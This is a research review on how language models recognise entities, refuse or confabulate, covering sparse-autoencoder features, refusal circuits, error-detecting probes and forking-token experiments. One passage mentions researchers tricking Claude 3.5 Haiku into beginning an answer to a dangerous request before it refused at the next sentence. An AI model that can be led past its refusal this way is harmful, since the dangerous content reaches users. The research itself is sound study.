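On 100 questions about unknown entities, boosting the unknown feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Boosting the known feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the known feature was boosted. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama boosting the known feature did not reduce refusals.

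Google trained the sparse autoencoders on the base model, which had not been trained to refuse. The same directions change refusals in the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning reused a distinction the base model had already learned.

The features may also affect recall itself, which matters more for confabulation. Ferrando and colleagues patched activations from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones to see where the correct answer came from. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name into its last token. Later heads carry attributes from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors". These later heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Boosting the unknown feature reduced attention even to a known name, and boosting the known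 feature increased it.

The researchers compared these changes with the effects of ten random features. In Gemma 2 2B, the known feature raised attention significantly more than all ten, and the unknown feature lowered it significantly more than nine. In the 9B model, the top unknown feature lowered attention significantly more than only one of the ten random features, but the second-best unknown feature lowered it significantly more than nine.

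### A default refusal and how it misfires

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline a question. It uses attribution graphs, which show how features strengthen or weaken one another and the output on a single prompt.

When Haiku had to continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. In the second case, features related to sport promote naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features promotes "I apologize". The "can't answer" features get their input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so they are on by default. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen the "can't answer" features and also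 seem to come on by default whenever a name appears.

When the prompt names Michael Jordan instead of Batkin, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". On this account, Haiku refuses unless features for something familiar suppress the refusal, so it doesn't need to detect that it lacks a fact in order to refuse.

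The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. Boosting the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes led to answers such as "Underspecified".

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. On the Batson prompt, none of the "known answer" features was active, and when the researchers switched them on, Haiku made up an answer. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the features found with Jordan were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them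 strongly enough, the "can't answer" features rose and Haiku refused.

Karpathy's name appears to have turned off a refusal that should have stayed on. This explanation holds only if Haiku could not name a real paper by Karpathy, which a single wrong answer doesn't establish. Haiku might have named one on another attempt, in which case the error was a failure to use stored knowledge. Like the Obama-in-Chicago error that Cheang and colleagues describe, the wrong answer also draws on a real association, since both Karpathy and the paper are well known in deep learning.

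Anthropic's researchers also report that activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan, and that interesting effects generally required changes much larger than the features' normal activations. The refusal side of the circuit can also activate for reasons other than ignorance. Another article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a case where playing a young child increases the activation of a model's "I don't know" feature even though the model knows the answer.

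### Do models use these features?

If an intervention pushes a feature far beyond its usual range, it may set off computations that the model would not otherwise perform. Che and Li tested this in Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the published steering at α = 400, and refusals and similar non-answers rose from 33% to 79% of 400 questions about unknown entities. They then set the unknown feature, at the last token of the name only, to a high value from its normal range. Non-answers rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When they set the feature at that token to the value that the published steering reaches, non-answers rose by 12 points.

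They also exchanged feature values between matched questions. Gemma failed to answer questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often than matched questions about known ones. Copying the unknown feature's value from the unknown entity into the known one reproduced 12% of this gap, or about 3.4 points. Copying in the other direction removed 7% of it, or about 2 points. With 148 pairs of questions, neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

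Another of their tests measures accuracy instead of refusal, so it is closer to the problem of invented details. It compares questions that use a common name, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?", with the same questions using a rare name, such as "What genre is BFP4F?" Over 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this difference (10.6 points), but copying only the known feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The hidden state at the name therefore contains information that helps the model recall the fact, but this feature doesn't carry it.

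Che and Li tested a broader signal, the average difference between the hidden states of known and unknown entities. They exchanged values along that direction.

| Signal | Share of gap reproduced by copying from unknown to known | Share of gap removed by copying from known to unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, known feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, average difference | 27% | 61% |
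| Llama 3.1 8B, average difference | 89% | 7% |

In Llama, the average difference is nearly enough to produce a refusal, but removing it does little to prevent one, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate. In Gemma, the pattern is roughly the reverse. The distinction between known and unknown entities therefore probably influences what these models do, but the two published features mark that distinction better than they explain the behaviour.

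### Replications in other models

The separation between known and unknown entities holds up well. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a feature in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B that separated the two with an AUC of 0.814. A simple probe reached 0.887, a difference too small to be statistically clear. According to Che and Li, steering that feature did not improve the model's calibration, and removing several features at once made it hallucinate more. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also report directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities, and steering along them changed the model's behaviour.

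Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, had less success with control. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a probe distinguished questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", without any ranking errors. Spelling may explain some of this, since the length of the name's input vector, which is available before the first layer, was enough for 83% accuracy. But the signal also separated well-known real entities from obscure ones, and odd spelling explains that less easily.

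Galeone and colleagues took a sparse feature that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones and boosted it by up to 50 times, which changed no refusals. They used a different feature from Ferrando and colleagues, in a later layer. Adding the average difference between invented and real entities made Gemma refuse less and invent more. The cosine between a direction that detects invented entities and one that promotes refusals was 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap.

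A direction with a small overlap can still control refusals. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found an overlap of about the same size in Gemma-4-12B (−0.14, with a direction that points towards familiar names) and tested the effect of steering along the familiarity direction. The questions were in Polish and asked about 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals for the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent but fabricated biographies of them. Random changes of the same size produced no refusals and garbled the text. As with the published features in Gemma 2, this shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that the model normally relies on it. Brzezinka applied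 the steering at every position and estimated the direction from the same athletes used in the test.

Brzezinka's other experiments show that a model can have a strong internal signal that a name is real and still have almost nothing true to write about it. In three other model families, the largest models never refused in 1,600 answers each, yet probes on their hidden states separated real from invented names with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.79 for a classifier that used only the spelling. One of these models, Qwen3-14B, answered mostly correctly about only 7 of 240 real Polish people and cities, many of them obscure.

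Refusal by default probably comes from fine-tuning. In an informal test of the base version of Gemma 2 2B, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports no default refusal. For "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the top answer was golf. Doubling features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin made basketball the top answer, at 12.5%. This is weak evidence about recognition itself, because those 4,697 features probably include many about basketball. Removing them from the Jordan prompt also hurt the correct answer no more than removing the same number of random features.

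### From entities to single facts

A signal that marks a transition within a biography has to distinguish between facts about the same person. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) looked for such a signal in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*. They built a dataset of football players, films, cities and songs, and found that Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one attribute but not another for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities (51%). Ferrando and colleagues' labelling scheme would classify many of these entities as "known" and discard others.

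Tamoyan and colleagues labelled a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as "forgotten" if the reverse was true. They trained a probe on the hidden state of the last token before the answer, and it separated known from forgotten facts with an AUC of 0.896 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.903 in Gemma 2 9B. In Pythia, an older family of open models, the AUC was 0.551, barely above chance, for the smallest version, which has 70 million parameters, and 0.846 for the 12-billion-parameter version.

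These numbers are evidence of a signal for individual facts that exists before the model writes the answer, but they may overstate how well it would work in ordinary text. A token that the model ranks 400th counts as known here, though the model would almost never write it, and many harder cases in the middle of the ranking are excluded. A probe could also get part of its score from the kind of question. If a model usually knows which country a city is in but seldom knows its elevation, the word "elevation" already predicts failure well. The strictest test would compare the same kind of fact across entities, and different facts about one entity.

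Ferrando and colleagues found a weaker signal in the chat version of the earlier Gemma 2B. They excluded refusals and looked for features whose activation, after the question but before the answer, differed between correct and incorrect answers. The best one predicted errors with an AUC of 0.732. It also activates on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. *HalluSAE* (2026) links individual features to specific kinds of error, such as altered numbers and swapped entities. These features could help sort errors by type, but the link alone doesn't show that they activate before the error.

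### A well-known person with invented details

Suppose a model writes this biography, whose last sentence is invented for the example:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the Chemistry prize in 1911. In the winter of 1896 she lectured in Vienna, where she lodged with Hedwig Lauterbach.

The known-entity feature should be active at "Curie". In this kind of model, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so a reading taken there cannot mark a transition two sentences later. If the model wrote "Curie" again in the last sentence, the feature would probably be active again, because she is just as famous there.

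New names only sometimes help detect confabulation. The known-entity feature may well be active on "Vienna" even when that detail is false, because the name is familiar. The invented name "Hedwig Lauterbach" might activate the unknown-entity feature, but Ferrando and colleagues read that feature at the last token of a name, when the reader has already seen the whole name. The feature might also activate on the real name of an obscure landlady if the user had supplied one. A wrong year may not activate either feature, since the researchers selected both features using names.

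The circuit in Haiku suggests how such a biography could arise. Recognising Curie turns off the default refusal at the start of the answer, and the model then attempts one fact after another, including some it cannot recall. Accuracy could then decline after the first sentence, as Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-4o's biographies, without any switch from recall to invention. But Anthropic's graphs for factual questions cover the start of a short reply, and it isn't clear whether the "can't answer" features could still interrupt a biography halfway through.

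In the same study, researchers tricked Haiku into starting to answer a dangerous request, and it began to refuse only at the start of the next sentence. Features that respond to a new sentence helped cause the refusal, while within a sentence, grammar and consistency mostly kept the model answering. If the model's uncertainty about facts works the same way, the best chance to stop the Vienna story would be before "In the winter", several tokens ahead of the first false detail.

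No published study appears to have tracked the known- and unknown-entity features through a long answer. Obeso and colleagues come closest, but they train new probes to score entities in long texts instead of using these features.

An experiment could use the chat version of Gemma 2, for which researchers have already identified the features. The model would write a biography of several hundred words for each of a range of people, from famous to obscure. The experimenters would record both features at every token and a fact-level score just before each name, date or number. They would then ask the model about each detail separately, several times, to find out which of the unsupported details concern facts it can state in isolation. To control for word type and position, they would compare each unsupported detail with supported details of the same kind from a similar place in the same biography.

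If a model still recognizes an entity after it runs out of facts about it, the known-entity feature should be equally active at mentions of Curie before true and false details. The fact-level score should fall shortly before "Vienna", and fall further for facts that the model cannot state on its own. Experimenters could then copy the score's value from a supported detail to the token before an unsupported one, and vice versa, keeping it within its normal range as Che and Li did. Models seldom refuse halfway through a biography, so a better measure of the effect than refusals would be whether the model hedges, omits the detail or gives a different one each time. The fact-level probe may also need new training data, because Tamoyan and colleagues' prompts specify the next fact, whereas in a biography the model chooses it.

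## Whether recall and confabulation look different inside the model

A fact-level score can mark the onset of confabulation only if recall fails just before the false detail. Cheang and colleagues argue that in one class of errors, the model recalls something about the person in the usual way, but it is the wrong thing. They compared these errors with correct answers and with plain inventions in the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

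### Sorting errors by their dependence on the name

The models completed 12,293 short prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, without a source document. The researchers marked each answer as right or wrong, then sorted the wrong ones with an intervention. They blocked attention to the person's name, so that later tokens could not draw on it, and measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

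JS(*P*, *Q*) = H(*M*) − ½H(*P*) − ½H(*Q*), with *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

Here *P* is the normal set of probabilities, *Q* is the set with the name blocked, and H is entropy. The result is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing and 1 bit if the two sets have no tokens in common.

The numbers below are invented to work through two of their illustrations. Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 0.85 as Barack Obama's birthplace and three other cities 0.05 each, but gives all four cities 0.25 when his name is blocked. The divergence is 0.28 bits. For Brenda Johnston, whom the model has stored nothing about, it might give Portland 0.28 and three other cities 0.24 each. Blocking her name again gives 0.25 for each city, so the divergence is only 0.001 bits.

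The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues call wrong answers above this threshold "associated hallucinations" and the rest "unassociated hallucinations". Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

This procedure partly determines its own result, because it defines an associated hallucination as one that depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. A confident prediction such as "Chicago" can also change more than one spread evenly over many answers, so the method partly sorts errors by confidence. An answer can also depend on the name without any knowledge of the person, through the kind of name-based guess that Saynova and colleagues describe.

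Guessing from names is probably not the main source of associated hallucinations, though. Such guesses should be at least as common for obscure people as for well-known ones, but associated hallucinations made up 1% of Llama's answers about people with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% of its answers about people with the most.

### The three steps of recall

Early layers must add facts to the hidden state at a name before attention can carry them to the end of the prompt. Upper layers then turn those facts into an answer. In the Obama example, the hidden state at "Obama" comes to include a link to Chicago, which attention carries to the end of the prompt, and the model answers "Chicago". The same link would give a true answer if the prompt asked which city Obama taught law in. For Johnston, the early layers have few facts to add, so the model produces a city that merely fits the sentence.

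Measurements in Llama fit this account:

| Measure | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the name's hidden state, relative to correct answers | 1 | about 1 | about 0.95 in layers 10–15 |
| Amount that attention carries from the name to the last token | large | large | smaller |
| Average cosine similarity between last-token states in the same class, layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |

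The last-token states of unassociated hallucinations resemble one another because the prompt's wording dominates them. The states for correct answers and associated hallucinations differ more from person to person, and these two classes overlap almost completely.

Cheang and colleagues also disrupted each step and found that all three mattered more for correct answers and associated hallucinations than for unassociated hallucinations. They acknowledge that the attention result follows from their labels and treat the other two as independent checks. The check at the name is only partly independent, because information at the name must pass through attention to reach the answer. The lengths and similarities are better evidence because the researchers did not use them to assign the labels.

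They then tested how well several detectors could separate each class of error from correct answers. These are the AUCs for Llama:

| Detector | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
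| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

In Mistral, the last-token probe reached 0.63 and 0.92. Fine-tuning gave similar results. After the researchers trained Llama to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new prompts of that kind but only 28% of prompts that had led to associated hallucinations. That was about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on prompts it had answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised their refusal rate to only 33%.

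Still, the best probe did better than chance on associated hallucinations, with an AUC of 0.69 (95% CI 0.66 to 0.72). Llama's hidden states therefore contain some information about these errors beyond whether the model is recalling something.

### A normal signal across an onset

A model might write "Barack Obama was born in Chicago in 1961 and later taught law there." A signal of recall could be as strong at "Chicago", where the confabulation begins, as at "1961", which is correct, so there may be no departure from stored knowledge for a detector to find.

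Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors overall. For the most-viewed people, 14% of answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so associated hallucinations made up 29% of the errors. A detector with an AUC of 0.69 on associated hallucinations and 0.93 on unassociated ones would score about 0.86 on that mix, so a good average can hide poor performance on associated hallucinations. The proportions could be quite different in biographies.

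In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created misleading associations by training small models on profiles of invented people. A surname fixed an attribute such as birth city with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but most, including probes, did poorly at 0.9. They also trained models to refuse questions about people absent from the training text. Refusals fell as ρ rose, and increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

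These models had stored only a rule about the absent people's surnames, not facts about the people themselves. Their answers about these people were therefore confabulations even when correct, and were hard to tell from recall when the rule was strong. Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in two much larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Most detectors were barely better than chance when the people or things in the question and in the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

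### Evidence that errors leave a trace

Other researchers find clearer differences between recall and error, including on facts the model can recall when prompted differently. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, prompted Llama 2 7B Chat for the same fact in different words and compared the prompts that succeeded with those that failed. They converted the hidden state at each layer into a next-token prediction. The probability of the model's answer usually rose steeply in the middle to later layers when the answer was correct, but seldom when it was wrong. A classifier that used only these layer-by-layer probabilities distinguished correct from wrong answers with 88% accuracy.

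Holding the fact constant is a strong design, but many of the failures were not false claims. Asked for the scholar Isaac Barrow's field, the model correctly answered mathematics to one prompt but replied to another that his field was unclear. In a sample of about 200 failures, nearly half were uncertain or irrelevant replies. The classifier may partly detect whether the model is answering at all, or which wording the prompt used.

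Simhi and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model gave it in all six attempts, then changed the prompt. Models then got between 4% and 24% of known facts wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when told to be factual and precise. Linear classifiers used hidden states to distinguish correct answers, errors on facts the model knew and errors on facts it didn't know. Guessing would be 33% accurate. The classifiers were about 50% accurate after mild changes to the prompt and 60–70% accurate when it contained examples of wrong answers, so the hidden states differ only moderately between these cases.

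The strongest opposing evidence comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. A linear probe then scored the hidden state that resulted from reading the question together with each answer. For each question, they calculated:

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

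The probe's *K* was higher than that of any score based on the model's output probabilities, for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Because *K* compares answers to the same question, the probe cannot get a high *K* just by detecting which questions are hard.

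One of their examples closely resembles the Obama error. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The probe gave "BMW" only 0.02, "Volvo" 0.08 and "Volvo Buses" 0.47. It ranked all eight pairs correctly, while the model's own probabilities ranked three correctly.

The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was still below 0.5, so a detector that flagged everything under 0.5 would reject the right answer along with the wrong ones. Ranking the candidates for one question is easier than judging a single answer on its own. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Picking a correct answer whenever one had been sampled would have raised it to 44.3%, although Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct samples were lucky guesses.

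In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) support a middle position. They separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Across four models and two datasets, probes had AUCs of 0.75–0.86 on repeated errors and 0.86–0.96 on varying ones. When they trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, AUCs on repeated errors fell to 0.69–0.79.

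Adding hidden states from a second model given the same answer raised the same-dataset range for repeated errors to 0.81–0.93. The second model may have stored the fact that the first one lacks. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error.

### Datasets, definitions or where the probe reads

Differences between datasets explain some of the disagreement. The trivia questions that Tan and colleagues used cover many topics, so a probe can gain accuracy by learning which topics are hard. Four fixed prompts offer less variation in topic. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, found that the share of attention on earlier text separated hallucinated from factual output on a dataset of news articles but not on one of factual errors. But datasets cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Gekhman and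 colleagues also asked about spouses, and their within-question comparison removes differences in difficulty.

Differences in how the papers define error matter more. Cheang and colleagues classify a wrong answer by whether it depends on the name in the question, and Simhi and colleagues by whether the model can give the right answer. If a model says Obama was born in Chicago but answers Honolulu when asked again, the first answer is both an associated hallucination and an error despite knowledge. If the model never learned his birthplace, "Chicago" can still be an associated hallucination, but the model has no correct answer for a probe to find. Mixing the two cases could produce a modest AUC like 0.69, even if a probe worked well on one of them.

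Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, help explain why probes look better on mixed data. Across 12 models, they blocked attention to the key words of the question and checked whether a probe's classification of the answer changed. The classifications that changed tended to concern popular subjects, and the model's answers were more accurate in those cases. For obscure subjects, the classification often stayed the same, even when the probe was applied to the answer without the question. Some of the probe's success on obscure subjects may therefore come from detecting answers that look like guesses. For popular subjects, the probe relies on information passing from question to answer, and Cheang and colleagues find that this flow is similar in correct answers and associated hallucinations.

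Results also depend on which token the probe reads. Cheang and colleagues studied recall at the last token before the answer, whereas Gekhman and colleagues let the model process the answer first. In Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probes on trivia answers from Mistral 7B Instruct had an AUC of 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the answer. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the figures were 0.77 and 0.83. Even at the answer, a probe for questions on which the model usually repeated one wrong answer had an AUC of only 0.59–0.67, compared with 0.84–0.90 for questions that drew many different answers.

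The choice of layer is a weaker explanation. Orgad and colleagues often got their best results in the middle to later layers, whereas Cheang and colleagues used the final layer for their last-token probe. But that probe reached 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations, so the final layer is not generally a poor place to probe.

A direct test would apply a probe after the answer in the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues identified. For the same prompt, it would compare the hidden state after the false answer "Chicago" with the state after the correct answer "Honolulu", separately for facts the model can and cannot state elsewhere. If "Honolulu" scored higher, the model would have a usable signal of the error, but only after writing "Chicago". A detector that relied on this comparison would also need to supply "Honolulu" itself, because a biography in progress contains only the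 answer the model chose.

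## Branching experiments on when a generation commits to a false answer

Researchers use branching experiments to find the point in an answer at which an error becomes likely. They keep the prompt and the first part of the answer fixed, have the model finish it many times with random sampling, and count how often each outcome occurs. They then repeat this from later points in the answer.

Suppose a model has written that Elna Torvald "won the Viklund Medal for her work on resins and died in". Of 100 continuations sampled from that point, 40 put her death in Lund, 35 in Gothenburg and 25 in Stockholm. If the next token is "Lund", all 100 continuations sampled after it put her death in Lund. The shares of the different endings form the outcome distribution, and a token at which they change abruptly, such as "Lund" here, is a forking token.

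### Following the final answer token by token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this idea to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which mostly answered questions by reasoning step by step without a source document. They first recorded one answer in which the model always took its most probable token. At each position they listed up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5%, put each into the text in turn and sampled 30 continuations from it. A second model extracted the final answer from every continuation. The outcome distribution at position *t* is then

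*oₜ* = Σ *p*(*w*) · *oₜ,w*

Here *p*(*w*) is the chance that the model writes token *w* next, and *oₜ,w* is the distribution of final answers after it writes *w*. Because *oₜ* is an average over the possible next tokens, a token's probability limits how much it can change the distribution. If the model had a 54% chance of writing the token it wrote, that token can shift at most 46% of the probability between answers.

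One of their examples comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until token 34, the leading final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At that token, the model wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Sara, who was born on June 19, but in 1967. Continuations with "Robin" at the same position ended quite differently. The model went on to place Sara in a film she was not in, a small case of snowballing.

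The leading answer had only about 40% of the probability at the first token. At the end, Mia Sara had almost 100%, and the model's stated confidence was similar when asked. Checking only the finished answer would not reveal the earlier uncertainty.

### How often, and where, answers fork

To count forks automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start. They then used a Bayesian change-point model to fit straight-line segments to these distances and estimate where the breaks between segments fell. They counted an answer as having an abrupt change if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as no breaks.

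| Task | Answers with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% |
| StoryCloze (writing a short story) | 7% |
| GSM8k (mathematics, free answer) | 27% |
| AQuA (mathematics, multiple choice) | 30% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 32% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% |

With about 30 questions per task, the HotpotQA figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 50%. The shares also include changes towards correct answers. In LastLetter, many changes came at the end, when the model wrote out its answer. The counts also depend on the change-point model's settings, which the researchers tuned by hand because the model tended to find breaks in nearly flat series.

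Many of the forks were at words that carry content. In a physics question, the fork was the "9" in "a = 9.8 m/s²". GPT-3.5 had a 54% chance of writing "9" and a 29% chance of writing "8". The equation in its previous sentence came to 8.9, the correct option. Other forks were at tokens that look harmless. In one mathematics problem, whether the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" changed the most likely final answer from $504 to $3,528. Both were wrong, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start.

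Many of the clearest change points fell on tokens that the model was likely to write, and change points in general did not fall on especially unlikely tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the limit above, since a token with a 95% chance can shift at most 5% of the probability. Some of these change points may be noise. Others may be one token late, because a token's effect first appears in the distribution at the next position. In "Mia Sara", for instance, "Mia" caused the shift, but the change point may fall on "Sara", which is nearly certain after "Mia".

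Noise is a serious concern with so few samples. If half of all continuations end in one answer, an estimate from 30 samples will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and one from 1,000 by 1.6. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) took 200 samples per position for 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 for a few, using two 8-billion-parameter models. As they added samples, most of the jitter disappeared, leaving curves that were flat or drifted slowly, with a few sharp jumps. This supports the existence of forks but suggests that many smaller swings in the GPT-3.5 curves were sampling error.

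The 2026 experiments also show that researchers must sample at closely spaced tokens to locate a fork. On a scale where 1 means a completely wrong distribution, the average error in the estimated distribution near forks was 0.07 when they resampled at every fourth token. It rose to 0.16 when they resampled at every sixteenth, which effectively missed the fork.

*Cliff Tokens* (2026) applies the same approach to mathematics, where the outcome is whether the solution is right. It estimates the chance of success from 64 continuations at each position and marks tokens at which that chance drops sharply. On problems the model had failed, removing a marked token and letting the model continue could restore its performance, compared with leaving the token in. For these errors, the text before the marked token could still lead to a solution.

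### Forks and stored knowledge

A fork marks where the answer becomes fixed in the text, which may have little relation to where the model stops drawing on stored knowledge. If a model has stored nothing about Torvald's death and samples a city at random, the outcome distribution narrows to one answer at the city's name. The same would happen if the model had stored "Gothenburg" but happened to sample "Lund".

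Some errors produce no fork. If nearly every continuation gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, the outcome distribution stays about the same from the first token to the last. The associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues describe could often follow this pattern. Branching is therefore best suited to errors that vary between runs.

### True and false completions of one prompt

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for prompts that a model sometimes completes truthfully and sometimes falsely. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, completed each of 61 short prompts 20 times without a source document, and Akarlar classified the completions by matching key phrases. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly with Naypyidaw 3 times,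 and falsely with answers such as Yangon 17 times.

Akarlar argues that the model must have the relevant knowledge, since it can answer correctly from the same prompt. That is plausible for Myanmar, but only four of the 27 prompts ask for a plain fact like this. By the paper's per-prompt counts, twelve contain a false premise that the model has to reject, such as the Amazon flowing through Europe. Another eight are about invented things, such as the "Krasnov Effect", so the model cannot have stored any facts about them. The model could also produce two correct completions out of 20 by luck.

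Akarlar then compared the model's next-token probabilities in correct and false runs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)]

*P*(*v*) is the average probability of token *v* in the false runs, and *Q*(*v*) is its average probability in the correct ones. The divergence is zero when the two match, as they must at step 0, when the model has read only the prompt. At step 1, after the first sampled token, the divergence exceeded 0.5 for 23 of 25 prompts, and it never built up gradually. Akarlar interprets the jump as an immediate commitment to a true or a false path.

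By step 1, however, the two groups are continuing different texts. A run that has begun to spell "Naypyidaw" will continue with different letters from one that has begun to spell "Yangon". Two true continuations can diverge just as sharply, since "born" is typically followed by "in" and "brought" by "up". The jump would be evidence of a connection to truth only if it were larger than the divergence between correct runs that begin with different tokens. Akarlar does not report that comparison, but acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the first fork, not its cause.

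The hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted how often the model would go wrong, with a correlation of 0.78, mainly by distinguishing kinds of prompt. The correlation was −0.05 among prompts about invented things and −0.20 among false-premise prompts.

### Patching one run into the other

Akarlar's main evidence comes from activation patching on eight of the 27 prompts. Akarlar tried to repair false runs by replacing the hidden state at one layer and one step with the state from a correct run of the same prompt, and tried to corrupt correct runs by doing the reverse. Each rate below for patches between runs of the same prompt is based on 24 trials per layer, three for each prompt.

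| Patch at step 1 | False runs that became correct | Correct runs that became false |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 28 layers | 33.3% | 87.5% |
| Average of 28 layers | 16.0% | 68.5% |
| State from a correct run of another prompt | 12.5% | not reported |
| No patch, prompt sampled again | 10.4% | not reported |

Akarlar concludes that false answers are easy to fall into and hard to escape, like a deep basin in a landscape. The missing entries matter a great deal for this conclusion. The control for repair is how often the model answers correctly without a patch, and the control for corruption should be how often it answers falsely without one. Akarlar compares both with the 10.4% correct rate.

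The per-prompt counts allow a rough estimate of the missing figure. Across all 27 prompts, 55% of the ordinary completions were false, 32% were correct and 13% fitted neither class. On the eight patched prompts, the model was correct only 10.4% of the time, so these must have been harder than average. If 13% of their completions also fitted neither class, about 77% were false, which is more than the average corruption rate of 68.5%. A patch that did nothing, followed by fresh sampling from the prompt, could therefore produce an asymmetry at least as large as the one Akarlar reports.

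This estimate would be too high as a control if the patched runs kept their correct first token, because a run that has begun "Naypyidaw" is unlikely to switch to Yangon by chance. The proper control would continue each correct run from its own first token without a patch. A second control would patch in the state from a different correct run, to check whether any disturbance makes the answer worse.

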